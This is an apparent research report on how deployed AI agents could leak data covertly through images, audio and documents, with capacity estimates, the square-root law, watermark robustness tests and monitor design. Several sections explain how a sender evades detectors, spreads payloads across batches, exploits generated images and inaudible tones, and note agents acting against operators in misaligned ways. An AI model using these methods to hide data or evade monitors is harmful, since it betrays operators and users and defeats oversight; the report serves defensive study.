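# Images, audio and files as covert exfiltration channels for deployed AI agents

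## How an agent's pictures, sounds and files can carry hidden data

Covert exfiltration through media means moving data out of a computer system by hiding it in ordinary-looking pictures, recordings, documents or other files. The practice is older than AI agents. *Stego Battlefield* (2026), which compares methods for hiding and detecting data in images, describes intruders who put malicious code inside harmless-looking images on cloud services so that their traffic looks like normal image downloads. It also describes malware that extracts commands from meme images on social media.

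AI agents are a new kind of sender of hidden data. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as a browser, a mailbox or a code interpreter, and sends messages or files with little human supervision. Agents now produce charts, screenshots, synthetic speech and reports in their ordinary work, and a company that blocked all of these would lose much of the agent's usefulness.

Steganography is the practice of hiding data inside an ordinary-looking picture, sound or file. The innocent item is called the cover, and the hidden data is the payload, measured in bits or bytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook example, in which a sender writes a message into the least significant bits of an image's pixels. The image looks unchanged, but a recipient who knows the rule can read the message. Steganography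 hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content, so a careful sender uses both. A monitor tries to catch the sender by inspecting the agent's outputs before or after they leave. The monitor can be a person, a program or another model.

### Confinement and the prisoners' problem

The underlying security question dates from the era of shared mainframes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program passed none of it to its owner. Unlike a program that computes wrong answers, one that leaks data generally leaves no evidence. Lampson listed ways a program could leak data, from the obvious (it writes a file that its owner collects later) to the obscure (it varies its load on the machine, and another program times the slowdown). The program could also encode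 data in the amount of the customer's bill, because its owner has to receive a copy. A restricted format for bills would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much stronger measures.

Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, meaning those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine. An agent's picture is like the bill, in that the agent is supposed to send it but it may also hold other data. The term "covert channel" has since widened to include any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies Lampson's problem to AI agents and uses the term in this broader sense, which covers data hidden in the content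 of a legitimate message. Metere calls signals in the timing, size, number or order of messages side channels.

Lampson's full remedy was masking, in which the customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For a bill, the vendor can publish its prices and let the customer work out the sum. Masking works for only some pictures. Software that the operator trusts can draw a bar chart from its numbers, but the operator has no way to compute a made-to-order illustration in advance. For customers who can accept some leakage, Lampson also suggested the less demanding option of bounding the channel's capacity. Capacity here means the most payload that an output can carry under stated conditions, and most practical controls on agents' media aim to lower it.

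Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, added the monitor in 1983 with the prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells must plan an escape, but they can exchange messages only through a warden, who reads everything and delivers only what looks innocent. In the modern version, the agent and an outside receiver are the prisoners, and the monitor is the warden. A warden can also alter what passes through. American postal censors in the Second World War shifted the hands of watches in the mail, which would spoil any message hidden in the time shown. A monitor can similarly re-encode an image before it leaves.

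Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traced the idea to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban. There a third party has to be able to decrypt each message and satisfy itself that nothing extra is inside. Simmons's smallest example leaks one bit:

1. The sender secretly holds two encryption keys where the third party believes there is one.
2. Each message therefore has two possible encrypted forms, and both decrypt to the same correct text.
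3. The sender uses the first key to signal a 0 and the second to signal a 1.
4. The third party decrypts the message, finds exactly the expected text and passes it on.
5. The receiver, who knows both keys, checks which one the sender used.

The third party concludes that the message conceals nothing, and Simmons granted that this is technically true. The sender conveys the bit by choosing between two equally acceptable forms. The same reasoning applies to any output. If a monitor would accept any of *N* versions of a file, and the receiver can tell them apart, the sender's choice of version carries up to log₂ *N* bits, or one bit for two versions and ten for 1,024.

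The amount of data an output can hide depends on how much of the output serves no visible purpose. In the two digital signature schemes that Simmons analysed, a signed message is three times as long as the message itself. One third is the message, another third protects against forgery, and the rest is unused. The sender can fill the unused third with a second message as long as the open one, and the signature still checks out for everybody. (A cryptanalyst broke one of the schemes in the week after Simmons presented the paper, but the other illustrates the point equally well.) Pictures and recordings have a lot of unused space, since two image files can differ in millions of values and look identical to a person. Metere therefore rates both as able to carry more hidden data than text.

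### Three kinds of leak

"Leaking data through images" can describe three quite different events, and a control that stops one of them may do nothing about the others.

Sometimes the secret is visible in the picture. *PixelLeak*, from the security company Glow, documents more than 13,000 internal images that appeared publicly on the code-hosting site GitHub, where coding agents had posted screenshots so that reviewers could see their work. Nobody hid the data, and no attacker was involved. A monitor that can read text in an image and recognise a billing record has a fair chance of catching this kind of leak.

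In other cases, the stolen text travels in an image's web address. The agent's reply instructs the user's browser to load an image from an outside server, and the server's owner reads the text in the request log. This works even if no image comes back. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects such cases on his blog, calls a common form Markdown exfiltration, after the simple formatting language chatbots use in their replies. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) reports an instance in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Microsoft has patched. Inspecting the image's pixels would not reveal the data, because it is only in the address. The remedy is to control which addresses the browser, or any server behind it, will contact.

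Steganography proper, the third event, is the only one that is covert exfiltration through media in the strict sense. It hides the secret in the file's content, such as pixel values, sound samples or parts of a document that no reader sees. According to Metere, security tools for agents mostly check which servers may receive data and whether a message contains recognisable content, such as a password. A picture with a hidden payload can pass both checks because it can go to a permitted server, contain no recognisable secret and look entirely normal.

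Attackers can also craft an image that makes an agent issue a malicious command when the image appears in a screenshot. The United Nations University (UNU) distinguishes this from steganography, which smuggles information to a recipient who has the right tool or key. The crafted image can still start a leak, since the command may be to send data out.

### What makes an agent leak

The best-understood cause is injected instructions. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the web page or e-mail it is working on as one stream of text, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that it cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. A sentence planted in a web page can therefore redirect the agent. Willison argues that data theft becomes possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate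 externally. An agent that reads customer files, browses the web and e-mails charts has all three.

A malicious add-on can do the same from inside. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, covers leaks through e-mails, documents and generated images or videos. The tool that sends the data may itself be malicious, or it may be a legitimate tool that injected instructions cause the agent to use. A poisoned tool can also change what another, legitimate tool sends and where it sends it, during normal use. Metere's list of entry points also includes malicious skills (packaged instructions that an agent loads for a task) and subverted extensions.

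The model itself may be compromised. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) considers a financial institution that runs an open model on its own machines because it does not trust outside services with its data. If someone has tampered with that model's training, the model can hide secrets from its prompts in public-facing text that looks innocuous. The paper also describes a way to train such a model so that simple detectors reading its internal state find little more than they would in the untampered version. The paper covers only text, so it establishes the motive and method for tampering but leaves open how well a model could learn to hide data in images.

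Finally, an agent might leak data to pursue an aim of its own. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, a study by the security company Irregular of whether agents decide by themselves to mount cyberattacks, starts from Anthropic's June 2025 finding that agents built on 16 leading models showed misaligned behaviour in scenarios involving corporate espionage and blackmail. That finding is evidence that a model may act against its operator, but much weaker evidence that it would hide data in a picture, which also requires a technique and a recipient who knows how to read the hidden data.

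These causes give the sender different resources. An attacker who relies on injected instructions must get the hiding method to the agent, usually in text that a monitor might detect. A malicious add-on can bring its own code and a secret key, and the model need not understand what is happening. It is prudent to design controls on Metere's assumption that the agent already intends to leak, and that the attacker knows what defences exist and chooses the encoding with them in mind.

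In every case, a receiver must be able to obtain the output in a form that preserves the payload. An image that stays inside the company leaks nothing until somebody forwards it. The receiver can get the output from a public web page, a shared folder or, if the attacker has posed as a customer, a customer's account.

Even a perfect content filter cannot prevent all leakage because, as Metere notes, the agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send. If a receiver expects 200 images at known times each day, the agent makes that choice 200 times and could signal up to 200 bits by leaving some images out, which is not far short of the length of an encryption key. About half the images would be missing, and an operator ought to notice that.

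### How much a secret weighs

Whether a channel can hide enough data to matter depends on the size of what an attacker wants to steal. A modern encryption key can be as short as 256 bits, or 32 bytes. A page of text, at 3,000 characters of eight bits each, is about 24,000 bits. A customer table of 10 megabytes is 80 million bits. The weights of a large AI model, which are the numbers set during training, can fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An attacker can usually make text and tables several times smaller by compressing them before hiding them, but compression doesn't shrink a key because its bits are random.

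To convert these sizes into rates, we assume a company's agent sends customers 200 colour images (1,024 by 1,024 pixels), 30 minutes of speech (one channel, 24,000 samples per second) and 50 documents each day. The images contain about 210 million pixels and the speech about 43 million samples. The table shows how much hidden data each output would need to carry for one kind of output alone to leak the whole secret within a day.

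| Secret | Size in bits | Per image | Per second of speech | Per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 256 | 1.3 bits | 0.14 bits | 5.1 bits |
| Page of text | 24,000 | 120 bits | 13 bits | 480 bits |
| Customer table, 10 MB | 80 million | 400,000 bits | 44,000 bits | 1.6 million bits |
| Model weights, 1 TB | 8 trillion | 40 billion bits | 4.4 billion bits | 160 billion bits |

Hiding the customer table in images would take 0.38 bits per pixel, a substantial load whose feasibility depends on the image format and the monitor. The page of text would take about one bit in every 8,700 pixels. Sending the key would take only 1.3 bits per image, which the agent could supply by choosing among three acceptable versions of each picture, because a three-way choice carries about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3).

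Stealing model weights through this deployment's images would be impractical. An uncompressed colour image has 24 bits per pixel, so even if every bit were payload, and the pictures looked like static, the transfer would take more than four years. Documents have no fixed size, so they have no such limit unless the operator sets one. Weights are a more realistic target on the servers that run a model for many customers, where legitimate traffic can reach hundreds of gigabytes a day. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that an attacker hiding a 1 TB model in such traffic might need about a day without a defence and more than 200 days against their detector, which checks text outputs against what the model should have produced. They add that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth having by the time the transfer finishes.

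Delay protects a key much less than it protects a customer table, because a key keeps its value until somebody replaces it. Suppose the example deployment can leak one customer table a day, and a control cuts its capacity by a factor of 1,000. Leaking the table would then take almost three years, but the remaining 80,000 bits a day could still carry more than 300 keys.

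## Estimating how much an image can carry

An uncompressed colour image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. This allows 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) colours, many of which people cannot tell apart (*Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, 2025). A red value of 200 looks the same as 201, so changes to the lowest-order bits go unnoticed.

The simplest estimate counts one hidden bit for each colour value. For an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

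1,024 × 1,024 × 3 = 3,145,728 bits, or 393,216 bytes

The example deployment sends 200 such images a day, which together could carry about 79 MB, or almost eight of the 10 MB customer tables. One table would need 26 images. A page of text would take up less than 1% of a single image, and a 256-bit key would need only 86 pixels. At 79 MB a day, a terabyte of model weights would take about 35 years to send.

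The estimate holds only if the file format preserves every colour value, as PNG does, and nobody inspects or alters the file on the way. PNG compresses a plain chart well, perhaps to 60 KB, because neighbouring pixels repeat. If a sender filled the chart's lowest-order bits with encrypted data, the file would grow to more than 393 KB, because random-looking bits don't compress. An operator who knows how large the agent's charts normally are could notice the increase. File size wouldn't reveal data hidden this way in a photograph, because a photograph's lowest-order bits already look random and its PNG file often exceeds a megabyte.

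*Hiding data inside images using orthogonal moments* (2019) distinguishes embedding capacity, the most bits that fit into a cover image, from steganographic capacity, the most that fit with a negligible chance of detection. The figure of 393,216 bytes is an embedding capacity. How much of that an image can carry in practice depends on whether the payload must stay invisible to people, escape a detector or survive compression.

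### Staying invisible

Engineers usually measure how much an altered image differs from the original by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. If *d* is the typical (root-mean-square) change in a colour value, then PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255/*d*), and a higher figure means a closer match. Replacing the lowest bit of each colour value with a random bit changes about half the values by one step, which gives about 51 dB. Replacing two bits per value gives 44 dB, three gives 38 dB and four gives 32 dB. PSNR is a crude guide to what people see, since it gives the same weight to a change in clear sky as to one in gravel, where it is harder to notice.

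One bit per value is therefore well below the most that an image can hide from a human viewer. Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *We Can Hide More Bits*, worked out the ceiling with a geometric argument:

1. Treat an image as a point in a space with one axis for each colour value. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 axes.
2. Every image within a given PSNR of the cover lies inside a ball around that point. The ball's radius is *d* times the square root of the number of axes.
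3. Colour values are whole numbers, so only the grid points inside the ball are valid images. Call their number *N*.
4. The sender can send any one of these *N* images, and the choice carries log₂ *N* bits.

The last step is the rule behind Simmons's two-key example, applied to a vastly larger set of choices. For a large image, the formula for the volume of a ball simplifies to about log₂(4.13 *d*) bits per colour value. At 42 dB, *d* is about 2, and the ceiling is roughly 3.1 bits per colour value, or 602,000 bits for a 256 by 256 image. (Petrov and colleagues write "bits per pixel" but count each colour value separately. In ordinary bits per pixel, the ceiling is about 9.2.)

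They also showed that a sender can get close to this ceiling. For a plain grey image at 42 dB, they built a scheme by hand that allows five levels for each colour value. Each value then carries 2.32 bits, so the image holds 456,509 bits, all of which the receiver recovers. With three levels, the image holds 311,616 bits at 48 dB. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has 16 times as many pixels, so the five-level scheme would fit 7.3 million bits into it, more than twice the simplest estimate.

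A real picture can carry less hidden data than a grey image, for two reasons. A pure black or white value can move in only one direction, which reduces capacity by at most one bit per colour value. The receiver also has to separate the payload from a picture it has never seen. Petrov and colleagues estimate that this reduces the capacity of a 256 by 256 image by 10,240 bits, based on how many distinct pictures a neural compression model can represent. At 40 dB, more than two bits per colour value remain after both reductions.

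This applies only to human viewers. A grey square with five levels of random variation looks blank to a person, but a program that counts the colours in the file would immediately flag it as unusual.

### Staying undetected

*Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) sets out the square-root law, under which the payload a sender can safely hide from a statistical detector grows with the square root of the space available. An image with four times as many pixels can safely hold only twice the payload, so the safe number of bits per pixel halves.

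Ker's simplest version of the theorem treats each pixel as a random bit that is slightly more or less likely to be 1 when it carries payload. Suppose that 60% of the pixels in clean images are 1, while pixels that carry payload are 1 half the time. A clean image of a million pixels contains 600,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 490. A payload in 1,000 pixels lowers the expected count by 100, which is well within the normal variation. A payload in 50,000 pixels lowers it by 5,000, or about ten standard deviations, and a detector that only counts ones would almost always catch it. In an image of four million pixels, the standard deviation only doubles, to 980, so the sender can use 2,000 pixels, rather than 4,000, at the same risk as 1,000 in the smaller image.

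In general, the trace a payload leaves grows with the number of pixels used, while the natural variation that hides it grows with the square root of the image's size. Ker proved that if the payload grows faster than that square root, a detector can become arbitrarily accurate on large enough images, and that if the payload grows more slowly, every detector does little better than guessing as images get larger.

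The bits of a real image are not independent, but the square root law has held up without that assumption. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods against four detectors across many payload and image sizes, and the results closely matched the law. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it.

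The law gives only the ratio between two images' capacities, so an operator needs to measure the capacity of one image first. Suppose tests with a particular detector show that a 256 by 256 image can hide 5,000 bits at a risk the sender would accept. A 1,024 by 1,024 image has 16 times as many pixels but can hide only four times as much at the same risk, or 20,000 bits. Scaling by the number of pixels would wrongly give 80,000.

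For hiding methods that adapt to the image's content, *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) uses a payload proportional to √*n* × log *n*, where *n* is the number of pixels. The logarithm raises the earlier figure of 20,000 bits to 25,000. According to the same study, the law can't be used as it stands because a smooth image can hide much less than a textured one. An operator would need separate starting figures for charts, screenshots and photographs.

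#### Spreading a payload over many images

An agent that sends 200 images a day can divide a secret among them. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker found that the square-root law also applies to the number of images, provided the monitor pools evidence from all of them. The safe payload grew faster in later experiments. *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) reports that in earlier work it grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.85, for sets of up to 16,000 images. The sender in those experiments had the same detector as the monitor. A sender with a detector can find images that barely affect its score even when full of hidden data, and put the most data in those.

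The difference between these growth rates is enormous for a large secret. At 20,000 bits for a single image, the 10 MB customer table is 4,000 times the safe load of one image. The example deployment would need:

- 20 days if the monitor judges each image separately and never combines the results
- about 86 days if the monitor pools its evidence and the safe payload grows with the power 0.85
- about 219 years if the monitor pools its evidence and the square-root law holds

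These times assume 20,000 bits, and the last two also assume that the monitor keeps its results for the whole period. Even so, they are a strong reason for operators to store detector scores by agent and destination.

Dworetzky and Fridrich found that when the sender and the monitor use different detectors, the safe payload is generally smaller and grows more slowly, regardless of whose detector is better. An operator may therefore also benefit from a detector that attackers cannot copy, even if its accuracy is ordinary.

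The square-root law does not apply when the sender knows the exact statistical distribution of the covers. Ker notes that such a sender can imitate the distribution perfectly, so the payload is undetectable and capacity grows in direct proportion to the amount of data sent. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) also states that the law is not universal, and attributes the disagreement to different views of what counts as a realistic hiding method. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, because it depends on every camera and scene in the world. A sender can come closer to knowing the distribution of generated images, because the sender may control the program that produces them.

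### Surviving compression

Websites and messaging services often convert images to JPEG, and data hidden in the lowest-order bits rarely survives. A sender who expects conversion needs a robust watermark, which is a hidden message built to survive compression, resizing and cropping. Such a watermark holds less data because compression turns many slightly different images into the same one, so the sender can't use the differences between them to encode data.

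JPEG first separates brightness from colour and halves the width and height of the two colour channels. It then divides each channel into tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each tile into frequencies (from broad shading to fine detail) and rounds them, many to zero. The rounding makes capacity hard to calculate, so Petrov and colleagues used a linearised version, LinJPEG, which instead deletes the finest frequencies and leaves the others unrounded. Even when set to delete no frequencies, LinJPEG halves capacity, because shrinking the colour channels leaves half as many values.

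To find a safe lower bound on capacity, let *N* be the number of images available to the sender before compression, and let *K* be the largest number of them that compression could turn into the same image. At least *N*/*K* different images remain after compression, so the capacity is at least log₂ *N* − log₂ *K* bits. For a 256 by 256 grey image at 42 dB, with LinJPEG set to quality 8 out of 15, this bound is 26,273 bits, compared with 602,000 before compression. The harshest crop that Petrov and colleagues considered leaves 904 bits, and a rotation by 30 degrees leaves 14,676. Their less conservative estimate for LinJPEG at the same quality, but at 40 dB, exceeds one bit per colour value, or 196,608 bits.

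At the lower-bound estimate, a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image could carry about 420,000 bits through LinJPEG. The example deployment's 200 daily images could together carry about 84 million bits, enough for one customer table a day.

That figure depends on several assumptions. Petrov and colleagues could compute the bound only for 16-by-16-pixel images, where it came to 102 bits, and they multiplied it to get figures for larger sizes. The bound covers a single transformation at a time, whereas a real service may resize an image and then compress it. It also limits visible distortion but not detectability. Most importantly, real JPEG rounds the frequencies it keeps, which can erase small changes that LinJPEG would preserve. The bound is therefore conservative for LinJPEG, but a real JPEG file may hold less.

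#### Why watermarking models carry so much less

Working systems carry far less than these bounds allow. Video Seal, an open watermarking model, embeds 256 bits in an image. Petrov and colleagues trained a much larger version, Chunky Seal, which embeds 1,024. Its images are about as close to the originals as Video Seal's (45.3 dB against 44.4). After JPEG compression at quality 50 to 80, the receiver reads 98.8% of Chunky Seal's bits correctly, against 99.7% for Video Seal. If the errors fall at random, correcting them would leave about 930 of Chunky Seal's 1,024 bits for the message.

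The larger payload requires a lot of computation. Chunky Seal's embedding model has about a billion weights, compared with 11 million for Video Seal's. An attacker would have to run that model somewhere the agent can reach, which is easier with a malicious add-on than with injected instructions.

Other systems from 2025 have payloads of a similar size. *SpecGuard* (2025) reports tests with 64, 128 and 256 bits. *Foveation Improves Payload Capacity in Steganography* (Qiu Lin and Kam, 2025) raised capacity from 100 to 500 bits with a design based on human vision. Its images have a PSNR of 31.5 dB, so colour values typically change by about seven steps, compared with fewer than two for Chunky Seal.

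Petrov and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap by making the task as easy as possible. They trained Video Seal on a single plain grey image, without compression or cropping, where the geometric argument allows about 600,000 bits. Video Seal embedded 512 bits without error, but the version trained for 1,024 got only 90% of them right. Video Seal also embedded 512 bits in an image with one sixty-fourth as many pixels, so it was making little use of the extra space in the larger one. A simpler model, with one linear layer for embedding and another for reading, reached 2,048 bits in the full-sized image, while the hand-built scheme reached hundreds of thousands.

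These tests are good evidence that the model's design, rather than the image, limits how much Video Seal can carry when the watermark doesn't have to survive changes to the image. They are weaker evidence about compression, because the hand-built scheme has no protection against it. Chunky Seal provides more direct evidence about compression. It quadrupled the payload largely by using a bigger model, without tuning the training settings, yet it still carries only about a twenty-sixth of the LinJPEG bound. An operator can use 1,024 bits as an estimate of what a published robust watermark carries today, but not as a physical limit on what an image can carry through compression.

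### Images that a model generates

A sender hiding data in a photograph has to alter an existing image. An image generator makes random choices, and those choices can carry data too.

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from a set of random numbers and turn them into a picture over many steps. The same prompt with different starting numbers gives a different picture. In the methods that *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (2025) reviews, the payload determines the starting numbers, and a receiver can run the process backwards to recover them. No original exists for the monitor to compare with the result. Running the process backwards introduces small errors, so the payload needs some redundancy.

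Many generators work on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, whose size is a better starting point for an estimate than the number of pixels. *DTAMS* (2026), a method for hiding data in generated images, uses a latent of 32 by 32 positions with four channels, or 4,096 numbers. At one bit per number, it would hold 4,096 bits, or 256 if the sender repeated each bit 16 times for reliability. A generator that also uses four channels, with one latent position for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, has 65,536 numbers for a 1,024 by 1,024 image. At the same rate, that latent would hold 65,536 bits without repetition and 4,096 with it.

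Each number can carry more than one bit. *DTAMS* reports rates from 2.4 to 14.4 bits per pixel, depending on how many of the generation steps carry data. As the rate rises, image quality falls from a PSNR of 42.3 dB to 31.7 dB. The data enters through the small latent, so multiplying these rates by the finished picture's pixel count would probably overstate the payload greatly.

Watermarks for generated images face the same trade-off between payload and reliability. According to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, capacity depends on the size of the latent and the amount of redundancy. Raising capacity can reduce image quality, increase reading errors or make the watermark less resistant to editing. Some watermarks, such as Tree-Ring, carry no message and only mark an image as generated.

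Generated images also weaken the protection that the square-root law offers. If the payload is encrypted and the starting numbers exactly follow the generator's usual distribution, the finished images will have the same distribution as the generator's usual output. Ker's exception then applies, and the safe payload grows in proportion to the number of images. Ker doubts that anyone could be certain a real system achieves an exact match.

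A sender with no special method can generate several pictures and send the one that matches the next part of the message. Ker points out that this takes a lot of work and carries very little. To send *k* bits in one picture, the sender needs about 2ᵏ attempts on average, so 10 bits take about 1,000 attempts and 20 bits take about a million. But a few attempts per picture are enough to leak a key over a day's 200 images. The receiver could read the message from visible features that would survive JPEG compression, such as which way a person faces.

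### Comparing capacity with the size of a secret

The table applies these estimates to the example deployment, with 200 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels a day. A sender who must meet several conditions can send no more than the lowest of the corresponding limits, and possibly much less. The figures for Video Seal and Chunky Seal assume that the payload per image stays the same at this size. Their watermarks are not guaranteed to escape detection.

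| Condition | Bits per image | Bits per day | What could leave in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit is payload and the image looks like static | 25 million | 5 billion | 63 customer tables |
| Invisible at 42 dB, plain grey image, hand-built scheme of Petrov and colleagues | 7.3 million | 1.5 billion | 18 customer tables |
| One bit per colour value | 3.1 million | 629 million | Almost 8 customer tables |
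| Survives LinJPEG at quality 8, conservative bound | 420,000 | 84 million | 1 customer table |
| Generated image, one bit per latent number, no redundancy | 65,536 | 13 million | About 550 pages of text |
| Undetected by a monitor that pools each day's images, from an assumed 20,000 bits for one image | 1,400 to 9,000 on average | 280,000 to 1.8 million | 12 to 75 pages of text |
| Robust watermark, Chunky Seal | 1,024 | 205,000 | 8 pages of text, or 800 keys |
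| Robust watermark, Video Seal | 256 | 51,000 | 2 pages of text, or 200 keys |
| Choosing one picture from about 1,000 generated | 10 | 2,000 | 7 keys |

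## Estimating how much sound and video can carry

Digital sound is a list of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. Speech software commonly produces 24,000 samples a second (24 kHz) and stores each in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Nobody can hear a change of one step in 65,536, so a sender can hide data in the lowest bit of a sample, as with the lowest bit of a colour value.

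The example deployment sends customers 30 minutes of speech a day. With one hidden bit per sample, that speech could carry:

24,000 bits per second × 1,800 seconds = 43.2 million bits, or 5.4 MB

That is about half a customer table a day. A page of text would fit into one second of speech, and a 256-bit key into about a hundredth of a second. By the same count, the deployment's images could carry almost 15 times as much.

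The estimate holds only for formats that preserve every sample, such as WAV or FLAC. Much of the audio people receive is in lossy formats such as MP3 and AAC, which discard detail that listeners are unlikely to miss.

### Where the data can sit

**Low-order bits.** *Combining Self-Embedding Audio Watermarking with Ultra-Low-Bitrate Neural Codecs* (Özer, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the lowest one, two or four bits of each sample in 16 kHz speech, hiding 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 bits a second. In all three cases the altered speech got the top score on PESQ, an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate speech quality. At 24 kHz, four bits per sample would come to 21.6 MB a day, or two customer tables. But PESQ predicts only what listeners would notice, and a statistical detector may pick up much more. The tests also didn't include compression or added noise, either of which would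 damage data in the lowest bits.

Özer and colleagues used the space to hide a compact copy of a recording within the recording itself, so that a receiver could restore any altered words. They made the copy with a neural codec, a pair of neural networks that reduce speech to a short code and rebuild it. One such codec needs 980 bits per second of speech. At that rate, the example deployment's 30 minutes of innocent speech could hide about 12 hours of stolen phone calls. The rebuilt speech scored low on PESQ, a measure of speech quality (1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4.64), but Özer and colleagues describe it as fully intelligible and recognisably the same speaker.

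**Frequencies people cannot hear.** Human hearing stops at about 20 kHz. Metere built a sender that transmits 50 bits a second using tones at 21.5 and 22.5 kHz, one for 0 and the other for 1. Without a defence, the receiver read every bit correctly. At that rate, thirty minutes of audio would carry 90,000 bits, or almost four pages of text.

A more sophisticated sender could send data much faster. Shannon's formula gives the capacity of a noisy channel as *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits a second, where *B* is the width of the frequency band and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For the band from 20 to 24 kHz and a ratio of 1,000, the capacity is about 40,000 bits a second.

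The example deployment's speech can't carry Metere's tones, because an audio file can represent only frequencies below half its sampling rate. The speech is sampled at 24 kHz, so its limit is 12 kHz. The tones need a sampling rate above 45 kHz, such as the 48 kHz common in video soundtracks. They also generally need uncompressed sound, because lossy formats usually discard the highest frequencies.

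**Very quiet tones under louder sound.** Metere also hid bits in tones 60 decibels below the loudest audible part of the signal, or a thousandth of its amplitude. The receiver read 99.4% of the bits correctly. Metere didn't state a rate for these tones, but at 50 bits a second they would also carry about 90,000 bits a day, less about 5% for error correction. One example used a 5 kHz tone, which speech sampled at 24 kHz can represent. MP3 and AAC save space largely by dropping sounds that louder ones mask, so this method works best in uncompressed audio.

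**Audible sound that encodes data.** Sonification, which turns data into audible pitch, loudness or rhythm, has legitimate uses in science and accessibility. Dial-up modems sent data as audible sound at up to 33,600 bits a second over ordinary telephone lines, but anybody listening would recognise that a modem's screech isn't speech. A tune attracts less attention but carries much less data. A tune with four notes a second and four possible pitches for each note would carry 8 bits a second, or 14,400 bits in 30 minutes. That is still enough for 56 256-bit keys, and the notes would survive MP3 compression because MP3 is designed to preserve what people hear.

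Metere argues that no classifier can reliably separate sonified data from real audio, because a careful sender can match whatever features the classifier checks and a strict classifier would flag too much genuine music. Metere did not test any classifiers, and the argument is less convincing for deployments that should send only speech, where any music would be out of place.

### What survives compression

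Audio watermarks provide the best public evidence of how much hidden data survives compression. *MelShield* (2026) explains that they face the same trade-off between payload, quality and reliability as image watermarks.

Published payloads are small. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger, 2026) puts 16 bits into each 3-second clip of speech, or 9,600 bits a day for the example deployment. *Multi-bit Audio Watermarking* (2025) puts 16 bits into each 10-second clip of music, which would come to 2,880 bits a day. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists payloads from 10 to 512 bits but mostly omits the length of sound needed to hold them. One exception is WavMark, which needs at least a second of sound to hold 16 bits and so could carry at most 28,800 bits a day.

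Designers have had little reason to attempt more than sixteen bits, which are enough to label the source of a recording. These rates are therefore not a physical limit, and neither is Chunky Seal's rate for images.

Brulec and colleagues tested their DeltaMark watermark and the established AudioSeal watermark on 2,000 clips. The table shows how often the receiver recovered all 16 bits. EnCodec, DAC and TiCodec are neural codecs, and a lower bit rate means heavier compression.

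| Processing | DeltaMark | AudioSeal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 100% |
| MP3, 32 kilobits a second | 96.5% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kilobits a second | 96.6% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits a second | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kilobits a second, four times in a row | 24.6% | 0.6% |
| EnCodec, 6 kilobits a second | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| EnCodec, 3 kilobits a second | 4.1% | 0% |
| DAC, strongest compression tested | 56.5% | 48.3% |
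| TiCodec | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary compression barely affects either watermark. Neural codecs do more damage because they rebuild the sound from a short description and lose whatever it omits. DeltaMark places its data in EnCodec's internal representation, in a form that the codec tends to keep. After a pass through EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second, about 46% of DeltaMark's change to that representation remained, compared with 24% of a random change of the same size.

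A success rate that is too low for labelling recordings may still be high enough for stealing data. At 6 kilobits a second, DeltaMark's message survives in 37% of clips. The example deployment's speech divides into 600 clips a day, so about 222 would arrive intact, carrying 3,552 bits in total. The sender would have to use some of those bits for checks, so the receiver could tell intact clips from damaged ones. If the checks took half the bits, the rest could still carry six keys.

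*NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) compared seven watermarking systems with 16-bit payloads and measured the share of bits that the receiver read correctly, which would be 50% by guessing. Depending on the system, the average was 92% to 98% across conditions such as filtering, added noise and volume changes, and 57% to 91% across six neural codec settings.

Bit accuracy can be converted into capacity. If a receiver reads a fraction *a* of the bits correctly and errors fall at random, each bit sent is worth 1 + *a* log₂ *a* + (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*) bits. After EnCodec at 6 kilobits a second:

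- the better version of NeuMark reads 98% of bits correctly, which leaves 13.7 of the 16 bits
- AudioSeal reads 61% correctly, which leaves about half a bit

WavTokenizer, a codec with extreme compression, left every system reading 55% or less of the bits correctly. At NeuMark's 54%, the 16-bit payload carries only 0.07 bits of information. When the recording was sped up or slowed down by as much as 20%, five of the seven systems read at most 62% of the bits correctly.

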